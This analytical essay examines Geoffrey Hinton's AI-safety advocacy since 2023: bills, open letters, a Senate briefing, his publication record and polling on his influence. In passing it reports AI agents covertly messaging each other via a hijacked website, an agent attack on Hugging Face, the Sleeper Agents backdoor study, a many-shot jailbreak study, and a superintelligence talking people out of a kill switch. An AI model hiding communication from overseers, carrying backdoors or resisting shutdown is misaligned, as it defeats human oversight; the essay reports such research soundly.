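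Wiener had partly addressed Li's concern by limiting the shutdown rule to copies the developer controlled. A developer would still have had to take reasonable care that other people could not easily turn its model into a weapon, and nobody knows how to ensure that once the weights are public. So Li was right that the bill would discourage open release of the largest models, but Hinton saw that as a reason to support it.

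The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. He said it could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He was right that size is an imperfect measure, since developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. But that was a reason to cover more models, and he signed no bill that did so. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. It left out SB 1047's audits and shutdown rule.

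### A ban until conditions are met

In October 2025 Hinton signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute that was much more radical than SB 1047. The signatories asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) described it as a call to suspend development of artificial general intelligence, a looser term that often means AI roughly as capable as a person. But the proposed ban would still let companies build such systems, along with specialised ones for medicine or science.

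Neither condition is easy to apply. LeCun thinks a takeover is science fiction, and others think no superintelligence could ever be safe, so "broad consensus" would need a definition and somebody to judge whether researchers had reached it. Researchers may need to experiment on very capable systems to learn how to control them, so a ban that prevented those experiments might never end. A government would also have to define the line between permitted AI and superintelligence, and recognise that a system was approaching it before a company crossed it.

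The most common objection is that China would go ahead while the United States stopped. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Hinton replied that governments cooperate when their interests coincide. He said they will not cooperate on cyberattacks or autonomous weapons, because they use these against one another, but that no government wants AI to take power from it, just as neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted a nuclear war. He proposed a network of national institutes that would study how to make AI benevolent and share their findings without revealing how to make it more intelligent.

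This is a good argument for sharing safety research, which a country can do without trusting anyone, but it is less convincing for a ban. Each government may want nobody to build an uncontrollable AI and still fear that a rival will build a controllable one first, and a government could gain by cheating on a ban that nobody can verify. Large data centres are hard to hide, which would help inspectors, but they would also need to know what the chips were doing.

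Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen criticised Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, for including Chinese scientists in a discussion of AI's dangers in April 2026. Sanders answered that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

### Halt, slow down or steer

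Hinton has signed a call for a ban and supported a slowdown, but he has said that neither should be the purpose of regulation. He told One Decision that he saw no chance of stopping the development of AI. In September 2026 he backed proposals to slow it (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). Less than two weeks later he told The Atlantic that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, and that its purpose was "not to stop people getting rich by developing things".

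These positions mostly fit together if he wants AI development in general to continue, but does not want superintelligence developed yet. He would welcome more time and would prefer companies to use it for safety work. The ban applies only to superintelligence and is conditional.

The steering wheel is a misleading image for Hinton's requests, because they would slow AI development as well as steer it. A regulator could refuse to approve a model, and a government could ban superintelligence. Moving a third of a company's computing power to safety research would also slow its other work. Hinton may prefer the image because it reassures politicians who worry about growth.

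### An international body for containment

On 13 October 2026 Hinton joined about 400 scientists from 34 countries in an open letter on AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. They wanted an international body to set standards for containing such models and to keep a registry of serious incidents. Nichols (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that nearly 70 of the signatories were Canadian. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who helped draft the letter, said the drafters wrote it after talking to people in AI and computer security.

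For the short term they recommended "strong sandboxing mechanisms including airgapping", as quoted in The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026). A model that is good at hacking may find a flaw in a sandbox's software, but air-gapped computers have no link to the internet, so a model running on them cannot attack an outside company directly, however clever it is. A careless employee could still carry something out on a memory stick.

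This proposal has the clearest link to a known failure, the attack on Hugging Face, which an effective air gap would very probably have prevented. LeCun, who did not sign the letter, blames such incidents on bad engineering. The letter's remedy is better engineering, so he and Hinton could both support it, though for different reasons.

An air gap limits testing, because evaluators cannot fully observe how an agent behaves online without connecting it or building a convincing copy of the internet. It also stops being useful when a company releases the model, since customers want agents that can use websites and send email. The scientists asked for models to be isolated only at first, with independent oversight. Isolation would give people time to study a model but would not make it safe.

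The registry would also help laboratories learn from accidents they might not otherwise hear about. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a German website and used it to leave messages for one another. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that the company's officials had known for weeks before the public found out in September. Aviation has long relied on published accident investigations, so that a fault found in one country's aircraft can lead to repairs everywhere. The scientists wanted companies to report every containment failure to the new body, which would eventually publish it. Delaying publication is sensible because an immediate report could show criminals a flaw that nobody had fixed.

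The scientists argued that voluntary promises were inadequate and wanted governments to work towards formal oversight. The proposed international body could enforce little by itself, since only national governments can fine a company or close a laboratory, although headlines described it as a regulator that would enforce standards. Henna Virkkunen, who oversees technology policy for the European Union, had told Reuters four days earlier that the EU's existing AI Act was sufficient for the risks from rogue AI. Canada was more receptive. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, had recently suggested an international "technology stability board" to regulate testing and release and collect incident reports, as Nichols describes.

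Hinton had also signed a call in September 2025 for international "red lines", meaning uses and behaviours of AI that every country would forbid, such as self-replication without human control. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* describes a suggested process. Governments would draft the rules, scientists would publish standards that others could verify, and global forums would endorse them by 2026. Countries would then negotiate a treaty. A containment standard for one kind of model is a smaller and more practical request than international red lines.

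### The statements and what followed

Hinton has put his name to many public statements. The six below show how their requests changed. The last column lists later events, which the statements did not necessarily cause.

| Date | Statement | Request | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety statement | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023 |
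| 4 June 2024 | "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" | Let AI company employees raise safety concerns without retaliation | California's SB 53 gave some of them legal protection in 2025 |
| 7 August 2024 | Letter supporting SB 1047 | Pass California's safety bill | The legislature passed it; Newsom vetoed it on 29 September |
| April 2025 | "Not For Private Gain" | Stop OpenAI's non-profit from giving up control of the company | OpenAI said in May that the non-profit would keep control, and completed a revised restructuring in October |
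| 22 October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Ban superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent US ban in September 2026 |
| 13 October 2026 | AI security letter | Isolate models that can hack; create an international body and incident registry | Too recent to judge; Canada's AI minister had already suggested a similar body |

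The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, kept its statement to one sentence so that people who disagreed about remedies could all sign it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, which was good evidence that worry about extinction was no longer confined to outsiders, but the statement did not commit its signatories to any action.

Hinton, along with Bengio and Russell, endorsed "A Right to Warn", a letter signed by 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. "A Right to Warn" asked companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts. It also asked that employees be free to go public if those channels failed. The request was modest and did not depend on any view about superintelligence.

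The letter on OpenAI had the most specific target. OpenAI began as a non-profit, which later set up a company under its control to raise money. In 2024 the company planned to end that control. Hinton, former employees and other signatories asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the non-profit, to block the plan. OpenAI changed its plan within two weeks of the letter. The non-profit now appoints the company's board and owns about a quarter of the company. This is at most a partial success for the signatories, because a non-profit with the legal power to put safety ahead of profit may never use it.

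### The Senate briefing

Sanders convened the private briefing at the Capitol on 16 September 2026. A week earlier, Curi (2026) reported in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* that he had written to all senators that Congress needed "SERIOUS discussions" about AI. The letter cited Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee who had just resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither company took the dangers seriously.

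The three speakers were Hinton; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Sanders invited senators of both parties and scheduled the one-hour briefing for four o'clock.

No one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak at the briefing, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026). In September 2023, by contrast, the Senate invited Musk, Altman, Huang and the heads of other technology companies to its first AI forum. Leaving out the companies kept the people with the most to gain from weak rules out of the discussion. But all three speakers were already worried about losing control of AI, and a sceptic such as LeCun could have told the senators which parts of the case other experts reject. An hour was also short for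 a subject that most of the senators did not know well.

According to NBC News, Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress had perhaps a year left to impose safety measures. His earlier forecasts have been both too early and too late, but the advice to start soon does not depend on this one. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law's first duties for developers of general-purpose models applied only in August 2025. If Congress wanted rules in force by 2030, it would have good reason to begin in 2026.

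The briefing came during talks about a bipartisan bill. On 10 September, senators expected to introduce one as early as the following week, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, was working on it with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Senate Republican leader John Thune. Their draft focused on biological and nuclear risks. Hinton worries about those too, but they come from people misusing AI, so the bill with the best chance of passing would have done little directly about AI taking control.

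Gold and Wu (2026) reported on 14 September, in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, that OpenAI supported these talks more than any other company did. People who suspect large firms of using regulation to keep out competitors could cite this as evidence. It could equally mean that the draft required little of these firms, since OpenAI had opposed SB 1047.

Two other senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on their own plan, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. A bill they introduced in 2025 came closest to what Hinton wants. It would have required developers to submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them.

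John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, planned to ask for unanimous consent on the day of the briefing, which would pass his bill without a vote if no senator objected. The bill would have required a company-controlled "kill switch" for AI systems, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. Kennedy thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections and unlikely in the weeks after them.

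One Republican colleague objected, and the attempt failed. The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) says, apparently in error, that the bill would give the switch to the government. It also reports that Hinton told CNN that week that a kill switch would not work in the long run, because he expects a superintelligence to talk people out of using it. A reliable way to stop today's agents would still be valuable, and the people who cleaned up after the July attack would probably have wanted one.

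McDaniel (2026) reported the same day, in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, that more lawmakers were willing to regulate AI than before but had no quick way to do it. A week later, Sanders and Casar, a Texas Democrat, presented the text of their bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The ban would be permanent and the agency would be a Cabinet-level department, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty like those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. The 2025 statement that Hinton signed allowed for its ban to be lifted, so his signature does not imply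 that he supports a permanent one.

By 29 September the bipartisan talks were at a standstill, and Cruz said he was frustrated. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," he said (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). He and Klobuchar agreed that their committee would not act before the election, so any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, before the new Congress arrives in January.

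That day, thirteen days into Hinton's year, Trump met AI executives at the White House, including Huang, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also attended and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

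## His research and technical contribution since leaving

Hinton wants companies to devote a third of their computing power to safety research, but he has published no safety research himself since he left Google. Since May 2023 he has put his name to policy papers and expert reports. Some people call him an advocate, which fits these publications but leaves out some relevant earlier research and his help to other researchers.

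### The publication record

The fullest list of his papers is *Geoffrey E. Hinton* in the computer science bibliography dblp, as it stood in April 2026. Google Scholar, Hinton's own *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), his publications page at the University of Toronto, and Profalytics' *Geoffrey E. Hinton*, which uses the OpenAlex catalogue, help to check it. Profalytics lists six works for the year to May 2026, but four of those entries are two reports counted twice, and the other two are papers about healthcare companies that appear to be someone else's. His university page is meant to list all his scientific publications, but its newest heading is 2022.

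He co-wrote two policy papers, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues' *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) and Chan, Winter and colleagues' *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). He is also a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an evidence review that Bengio chairs. He has the same role on its *First Key Update* and *Second Key Update*, both from later that year, and on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The table counts a preprint and its journal version as one work, dated by first appearance, and leaves out patents, datasets, lectures and open letters.

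| Kind of work | New since May 2023 |
|---|---|
| Technical safety work | 0 |
| Other machine learning | 0 |
| Policy papers, as an author | 2 |
| Safety reports, as a senior adviser | 4 |

The dating rule matters because Hinton and his co-authors had released five machine-learning papers dated 2023 as preprints between February 2021 and October 2022, when he still worked for Google. Four are listed in dblp, on subjects such as dividing images into objects and training networks without backpropagation, and Google Scholar lists a fifth, on medical scans. A paper from the second half of 2026 could be missing from all the lists, as Chan and colleagues' paper was.

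His research was already winding down before he resigned. Profalytics counts the different first authors on papers that list Hinton last, which is usually the supervisor's place. There were eight in 2019, six in 2020, two in 2021, four in 2022 and one in 2023. So retirement explains the gap in his research at least as well as his alarm about AI does.

The four reports are weak evidence of what Hinton contributed. He was one of 24 senior advisers to the 2026 edition, and other people wrote it. Arvind Narayanan, who thinks forecasts of human extinction from AI have no sound basis, was also an adviser, so being an adviser does not imply agreement with Hinton.

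### Safety research from before he was worried

Hinton did some technical safety work when he still thought superintelligence was decades away. In 2020 he was a co-author, with Yao Qin and others, of a method for detecting adversarial images, which are pictures that someone has altered slightly to fool a network. The network first classifies a picture x and then redraws it, as x̂, from its description of the class it chose. A picture is suspicious if

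‖x − x̂‖ > θ

where the left side measures the difference between the two pictures and θ is a threshold. If an attacker has tricked the network into classifying a cat as a lorry, the redrawn picture should look too little like the cat.

*Neural Additive Models* (2021), by Rishabh Agarwal, Hinton and others, tackled the problem of understanding what a network has learned. It gives each input its own small network and adds up the results:

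prediction = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A doctor could then plot f₁ to see exactly how a patient's age, say, changes a predicted risk. The basic model, however, cannot represent effects that depend on two inputs together.

Both papers count as technical safety work, but they were about ordinary reliability, and neither would do much to stop a superintelligence from taking control. Still, Hinton published more technical safety work before he became alarmed than he has since.

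### The *Science* paper

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* on 20 May 2024, is the journal version of the October 2023 preprint in which Hinton and his co-authors asked companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety and ethical use. The author list had grown from 24 to 25, with Bengio first and Hinton second. It included computer scientists such as Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who died before the paper appeared.

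The argument starts from the pace of change. Investment in training the leading models was tripling every year, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. If these effects multiply, the effective computing behind the leading models was growing by a factor of

3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5

a year. Meanwhile only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

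Bengio and colleagues then describe two ways people could lose control of AI. A system might learn the wrong goal, because its training reward captured only part of what the developers wanted or because it encountered situations unlike those in training. People might also hand over control voluntarily. A company or an army that pays people to check every AI decision may lose to a rival that doesn't, so each has a reason to stop checking.

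Their research agenda lists problems that need breakthroughs, such as overseeing systems that can produce false but convincing answers and understanding what happens inside large models. They also want better tests of what a model can do and whether it is inclined to do harm. They propose that governments adopt rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain abilities and relax if progress slows. Outside auditors would have access to a model's inner workings from the start of its development. Developers would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument with falsifiable claims, as aviation companies already do.

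This plan is in tension with the same paper's warning that tests can reveal dangerous abilities but cannot reliably rule them out. Nobody could at present make an honest safety case for a very capable model. Bengio and colleagues accept this, since they want governments to be ready to halt development until protections exist. An opponent could fairly call that a ban on the most capable models until the necessary science exists.

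The *Science* paper is a policy paper because it sets out problems without solving them, and it contains no experiment, new method or proof. Nobody can test its recommendations in a laboratory. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which it cites, instead reports an experiment that another laboratory can repeat. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training.

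### The paper on automated AI research

Hinton's other policy paper, from September 2026, has more mathematics in it. He is the fifth of 22 authors, alongside OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Chan and colleagues ask what would happen if AI systems did all the work of improving AI software. They write A for the quality of the software and assume that the amount of research labour grows in proportion to it. The growth rate of A is then

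(1/A) dA/dt = c A^(λ − β)

where c is a constant, λ measures how much extra labour speeds research up, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. With average estimates from earlier work, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is more than ten times faster after nine doublings, or

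4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The result depends heavily on those estimates, which come from three areas of AI research. In two of them, the 90% range for λ/β includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. The calculation also ignores shortages of computing power and data. Chan and colleagues acknowledge all this and call the evidence preliminary.

The paper recommends that governments require companies to report how much of their research AI is doing, and consider having independent evaluators test systems before a company uses them internally. Testing before internal use goes further than Hinton's usual call for approval before release. But the paper is still policy work. Its model uses numbers from other people's studies, and the paper helps governments prepare for fast progress without making any AI system safer.

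Sören Mindermann, a much younger researcher, is the last author on both policy papers and contributed to all four reports. Hinton has thus mostly joined work that others organised, which is normal for an eminent scientist in his late seventies.

### Why he left the research to others

Hinton's main explanation is his age. On the day his resignation became public, he told Lazarus that technical work was getting harder "because you have to remember all sorts of fine details". *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* reports that he also told MIT Technology Review he was "too old to do technical work", and adds that he would turn to philosophical matters. When Zhao (2025) asked him that winter about his sense of mission after the Nobel Prize, he replied, "My mission is not doing further research. I'm a bit old for that."

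In his June 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh, Hinton said he concentrated on the existential threat because people already recognised the others, and he thought he could be useful there. He thought those who dismissed the existential threat were "deeply wrong".

This is a sensible way to divide the work, because many researchers in their twenties can run an experiment better than Hinton can at 78, but very few of them could get an hour with a group of senators. By July 2024, his *Curriculum Vitae* had a section on television appearances, with seven examples from 2023, and listed one refereed journal paper since he left Google, the one in *Science*.

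But his age did not rule out supervising other people's safety research. By Profalytics' count, Hinton was last author on 38 papers in about ten years, with 26 different first authors. A prominent researcher could instead start a laboratory, as Bengio, who is 16 years younger, did in 2025. His non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build AI without goals of its own.

### A 30-year-old algorithm and a machine assistant

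By October 2026, fine details had become less of an obstacle. *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese account of Hinton's interview on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*, reports that he described using OpenAI's GPT to try out an idea about the wake-sleep algorithm. He had published the algorithm with Peter Dayan, Brendan Frey and Radford Neal in 1995.

Wake-sleep trains two sets of weights in the same network. Recognition weights run upwards, from data to hidden units that describe the data. Generative weights run downwards, from a description to invented data. In the wake phase the recognition weights describe a real example, and each generative weight changes to make the network better at reproducing it:

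Δg = ε sₖ (sⱼ − pⱼ)

Here sₖ is the state of a unit in the upper layer (1 for on, 0 for off), sⱼ is the state of a unit below it, and pⱼ is the probability that the generative weights gave to the lower unit being on. In the sleep phase the network invents an example from the top down, and the recognition weights learn to recover the description behind it:

Δr = ε sⱼ (sₖ − qₖ)

where qₖ is the probability that the recognition weights gave to the upper unit being on. Neither rule needs an error signal to travel back through the whole network, which was part of the attraction for someone interested in how brains learn.

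Hinton gave GPT a half-formed idea for this algorithm. It pointed out a problem and suggested an experiment, then ran one on a small dataset. The result looked promising, so Hinton told it to try a larger dataset, and it returned a new result within minutes. He compared it to having a very clever graduate student. A human student would have taken about a week, which is about a thousand times longer than a ten-minute wait.

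This is an anecdote, with no dataset or score to check. Even so, Hinton chose the problem and judged the results, and he used GPT for the part he had found too hard in 2023. His age is therefore a weaker reason for avoiding research than it was when he left Google. The work was on a general learning algorithm, so it would count as machine learning rather than safety work if he published it. The big project he has announced is a book, *Smarter Than Us*.

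### Lectures, endorsements and students

Hinton has lent his name to public lectures on other people's research. The AI Safety Foundation runs the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where a safety researcher explains the field. Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley gave the first series in 2024, Owain Evans followed in 2025, and Paul Christiano spoke in November 2026. All three do technical work. Evans, for example, helped discover that a model trained to write insecure code can start behaving badly on unrelated subjects. The lectures teach such results to a larger audience, but they would add to the field's research only by attracting people or money to it.

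He also endorsed *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues. They argued that current models, luckily, write out much of their reasoning in words that people can check for bad intentions, and that developers should preserve this feature. The ideas in the paper are not Hinton's, though his endorsement may lead more people to read it.

His formal advisory roles have less to do with safety. He has been the Vector Institute's unpaid chief scientific adviser since January 2017. In 2024 he became an adviser to CuspAI, a company that uses AI to design materials, for instance to capture carbon dioxide. His best-documented gifts, made from his Nobel money, went to clean water and brain research, though he may also have given privately.

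Several people close to him have taken up AI safety. Ilya Sutskever helped lead OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence and in 2024 founded the company Safe Superintelligence. David Duvenaud, a Toronto professor and a co-author of Hinton's, worked on safety tests at Anthropic. An undated University of Toronto page lists Cem Anil and Jimmy Ba among Hinton's students. Anil co-wrote *Sleeper Agents* and led a 2024 study showing that a long prompt full of invented examples of bad behavior can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Ba helped found xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

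The two students' careers are a reason not to give Hinton too much credit for his students' work on safety. He taught both, and they went in different directions. Sutskever had also helped found OpenAI in 2015, when its stated purpose was already to make advanced AI benefit everyone, so his interest in safety did not begin with Hinton's warnings. Hinton taught his students skills that some of them later used for safety, but his advocacy may not have changed their minds.

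### Experiments on maternal instincts

In November 2025, three months after proposing that AI should have something like maternal instincts, Hinton was asked whether anyone had begun work on the idea. He answered "Not really" and called such work "one of the great hopes". Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, quotes the exchange and describes an experiment that starts from the idea.

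Csaba Balogh, of Semmelweis University in Budapest, reverses the roles by making the AI a child at first, with a "mother" network that teaches it to care about people. In a small simulated world, thirsty people ask for water, and the child has two steps in which to help. The water is sometimes poisoned. The child can give it, replace it, or work on its own task for a reward. The mother network blocks harmful choices during training and is then removed.

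The child learns a score g between 0 and 1 for each possible action. An action gets a high score if it does no harm now and leaves a way to avoid harm later. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. If the child works on its own task, nobody is hurt immediately, but too little time is left to replace the water and serve it, so that action scores 0.2. Replacing the water scores 1. The program permits only actions that score at least ½, or the highest-scoring action if none does, and the child picks whichever permitted action it values most.

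Balogh shows why a firm veto works better than multiplying an action's value by its score. Suppose helping is worth 3 to the child and scores 1, while its own task scores 0.2 (the task's values are invented). If the task is worth 10, the product is 2 and the child helps. If the task is worth 20, the product is 4 and the child leaves the person thirsty. With the veto, no reward is large enough to make the child choose its task over helping. A fixed penalty can also work, but only if the child's rewards have an upper limit and the penalty is big enough. This is a useful caution for Yann LeCun's plan to build AI guardrails as penalties.

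The trained networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. In a second simulated world, where the child had to choose its words, they completed all 270 conversations without causing harm. But the first world has only 27 kinds of situation, and Balogh supplied the definition of harm in advance. The experiment doesn't test the difficult part, which is getting a large model to recognise harm in ordinary life.

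Balogh also does not test Hinton's hope that a caring AI would not want to remove its own concern for people. He protects the veto from the child's learning, and reports no general result on whether a child that could remove the mechanism would keep it. In this respect the design is closer to LeCun's hardwired guardrails than to a mother's love. The preprint shows that researchers can turn the proposal into experiments, but one preprint on a toy world is not yet a research programme.

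### Whether he is only an advocate

Since 2023, Hinton has contributed advocacy and almost no technical safety work. His known publications contain none, and his two policy papers, like his interviews, are meant to influence governments and companies. He has said openly that he is too old for research and has asked younger people to do it, so it would be unfair to call this hypocrisy.

Even one co-authored paper with a new safety method or experiment would make the claim partly false. The verdict could also change if a laboratory trained a large model using one of his ideas and found that it behaved measurably better. His indirect contribution would look larger if safety researchers said he had influenced which problems they chose, or if records showed that he had funded their work.

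In the October 2026 interview, Hinton suggested showing a model mostly good behaviour early in its training and introducing bad behaviour gradually, according to Huxiu. He could test this idea with GPT's help by training two small models on the same texts in different orders and comparing how often each one lies.

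## Evidence of his effect on the public, officials and researchers

Hinton chose public advocacy over research, so most of what he has achieved since leaving Google depends on whether he changed anyone's mind. Alpañés calls his transformation a turning point for the industry and writes that many people have since followed his lead. Many people did become worried after he did, but they had seen the same chatbots and may have reached the same conclusion without him.

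### Too many causes in one spring

A pollster who asked the same question in March and June 2023 would have measured the combined effect of Hinton's resignation, other AI news and the conclusions people drew from using ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and the open letter calling for a pause in AI development came out on 22 March. Hinton's resignation became public on 1 May. White House officials met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic on 4 May, Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to the Senate on 16 May, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction on 30 May.

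One way to separate Hinton's effect is to compare people who heard his warning with similar people who didn't:

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

Here A is the share of people who were worried among those who heard him, B is the share among those who did not, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after. If worry rose from 40% to 55% among people who heard him and from 38% to 50% among the rest, his effect would be 3 percentage points, not 15. The method's weakness is that people who read about Hinton probably also read about GPT-4, so the gap in worry between the two groups might have grown even without him.

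A survey already under way when the news broke would offer a better way to measure Hinton's effect. If the interviews ran from 24 April to 3 May, people interviewed before and after 1 May would have had nearly the same exposure to GPT-4 and the pause letter, and Hinton's resignation would be the main difference between them.

The cleanest design is an experiment that varies the messenger. Researchers would show everyone the same warning and randomly attribute it to Hinton, to an unknown scientist or to nobody. For a yes-or-no question, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

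n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share who would say yes anyway and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. With p at 50% and d at 5 points, that is 1,600 people per group, which an ordinary online survey could manage. There does not seem to be a published experiment of this kind on Hinton. The closest evidence is the finance paper that reviewers liked much better under a Nobel laureate's name, and those reviewers were judging economics.

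Even that experiment would measure only persuasion, because everyone in it reads the warning. Hinton may also cause more people to hear a warning in the first place, since editors give more space to a famous scientist who has just left Google than to an unknown one.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, taken before and after they listened. Surveying the same audience twice shows whether opinions shifted that evening, but it is weak evidence about the general public. The audience's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad was already 50.5% before the event began. People who go to a talk by Hinton are probably also unusually worried about AI beforehand.

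### What the polls show

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

| Pew survey | More concerned | More excited |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
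| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |

Concern rose by 14 points in the eight months that include Hinton's resignation, but those months also include almost everything else on the list above. The question is also about daily life, so someone worried about losing a job to AI counts as much as someone worried about extinction. The later rows are more informative. Concern did not rise between August 2023 and June 2025, although Hinton won a Nobel Prize and gave a great many interviews in that period. He may have kept it from falling as people got used to chatbots, but he was not steadily increasing it.

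Polls on extinction itself are harder to compare. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 55% of Americans were worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race. YouGov found in April that 46% were concerned about AI ending it, and in mid-May a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% thought AI threatened humanity's future. The pollsters asked different questions, so the 15-point gap between the last two figures doesn't show that Hinton raised concern. Comparing the first two in the same way would suggest that the pause letter lowered concern by nine points. The January poll does show that, months before Hinton left Google, about half of Americans would express this worry when asked.

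The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, asked Americans to list the events most likely to cause human extinction within a century and counted how many mentioned AI unprompted. The share rose from about 7% around the end of 2022 to about 12% in April 2023. With a few hundred people in each survey, that difference is barely larger than chance could produce. If the increase was real, it came before Hinton's resignation, though he had already spoken to CBS by then.

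Warnings about extinction may also be a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write that such warnings had not produced "sustained mobilization", because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. They found that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. This is a reason to expect Hinton's frequent warnings about jobs to have more effect than the warnings he considers most important.

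### Attention in 2023

Hinton's warnings drew attention. The New York Times put him on its front page on 2 May under the headline "He Warns of Risks of AI He Helped Create", according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked* (Royle, 2023) reports his claim that he was getting a new request to talk every two minutes. That rate would mean 720 requests a day, so his claim is best read as a complaint about the volume of requests rather than a literal count.

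At a conference in California that week, the rapper Snoop Dogg referred to Hinton without naming him, saying he had heard "the old dude that created AI" say it wasn't safe. Allyn (2023) reports that Hinton laughed at the clip and hoped Washington would get the message too. The remark is better evidence of Hinton's reach than a rise in searches for his name would be, because Snoop Dogg repeated the warning and said where he had heard it, but it shows that the warning reached only one person. Search data could show how many other people looked Hinton up, but not how many believed him, and some of them were presumably checking whether he was credible.

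### Whether AI researchers changed their minds

If Hinton influenced any group, AI researchers are a likely one because they knew his work. The research group AI Impacts surveyed them in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023, with mostly identical questions. Hinton resigned between the two surveys, during what AI Impacts called "an eventful fourteen months".

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
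| Respondents | about 700 | 2,778 |
| Conferences and journals they had published in | 2 | 6 |
| Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of this through loss of control | 10% | 10% |
| Average chance that human-level AI turns out "extremely bad" | 14% | 9% |

The median answers were the same in both years, including for the question on loss of control, which is the closest to Hinton's argument. The average chance respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome fell.

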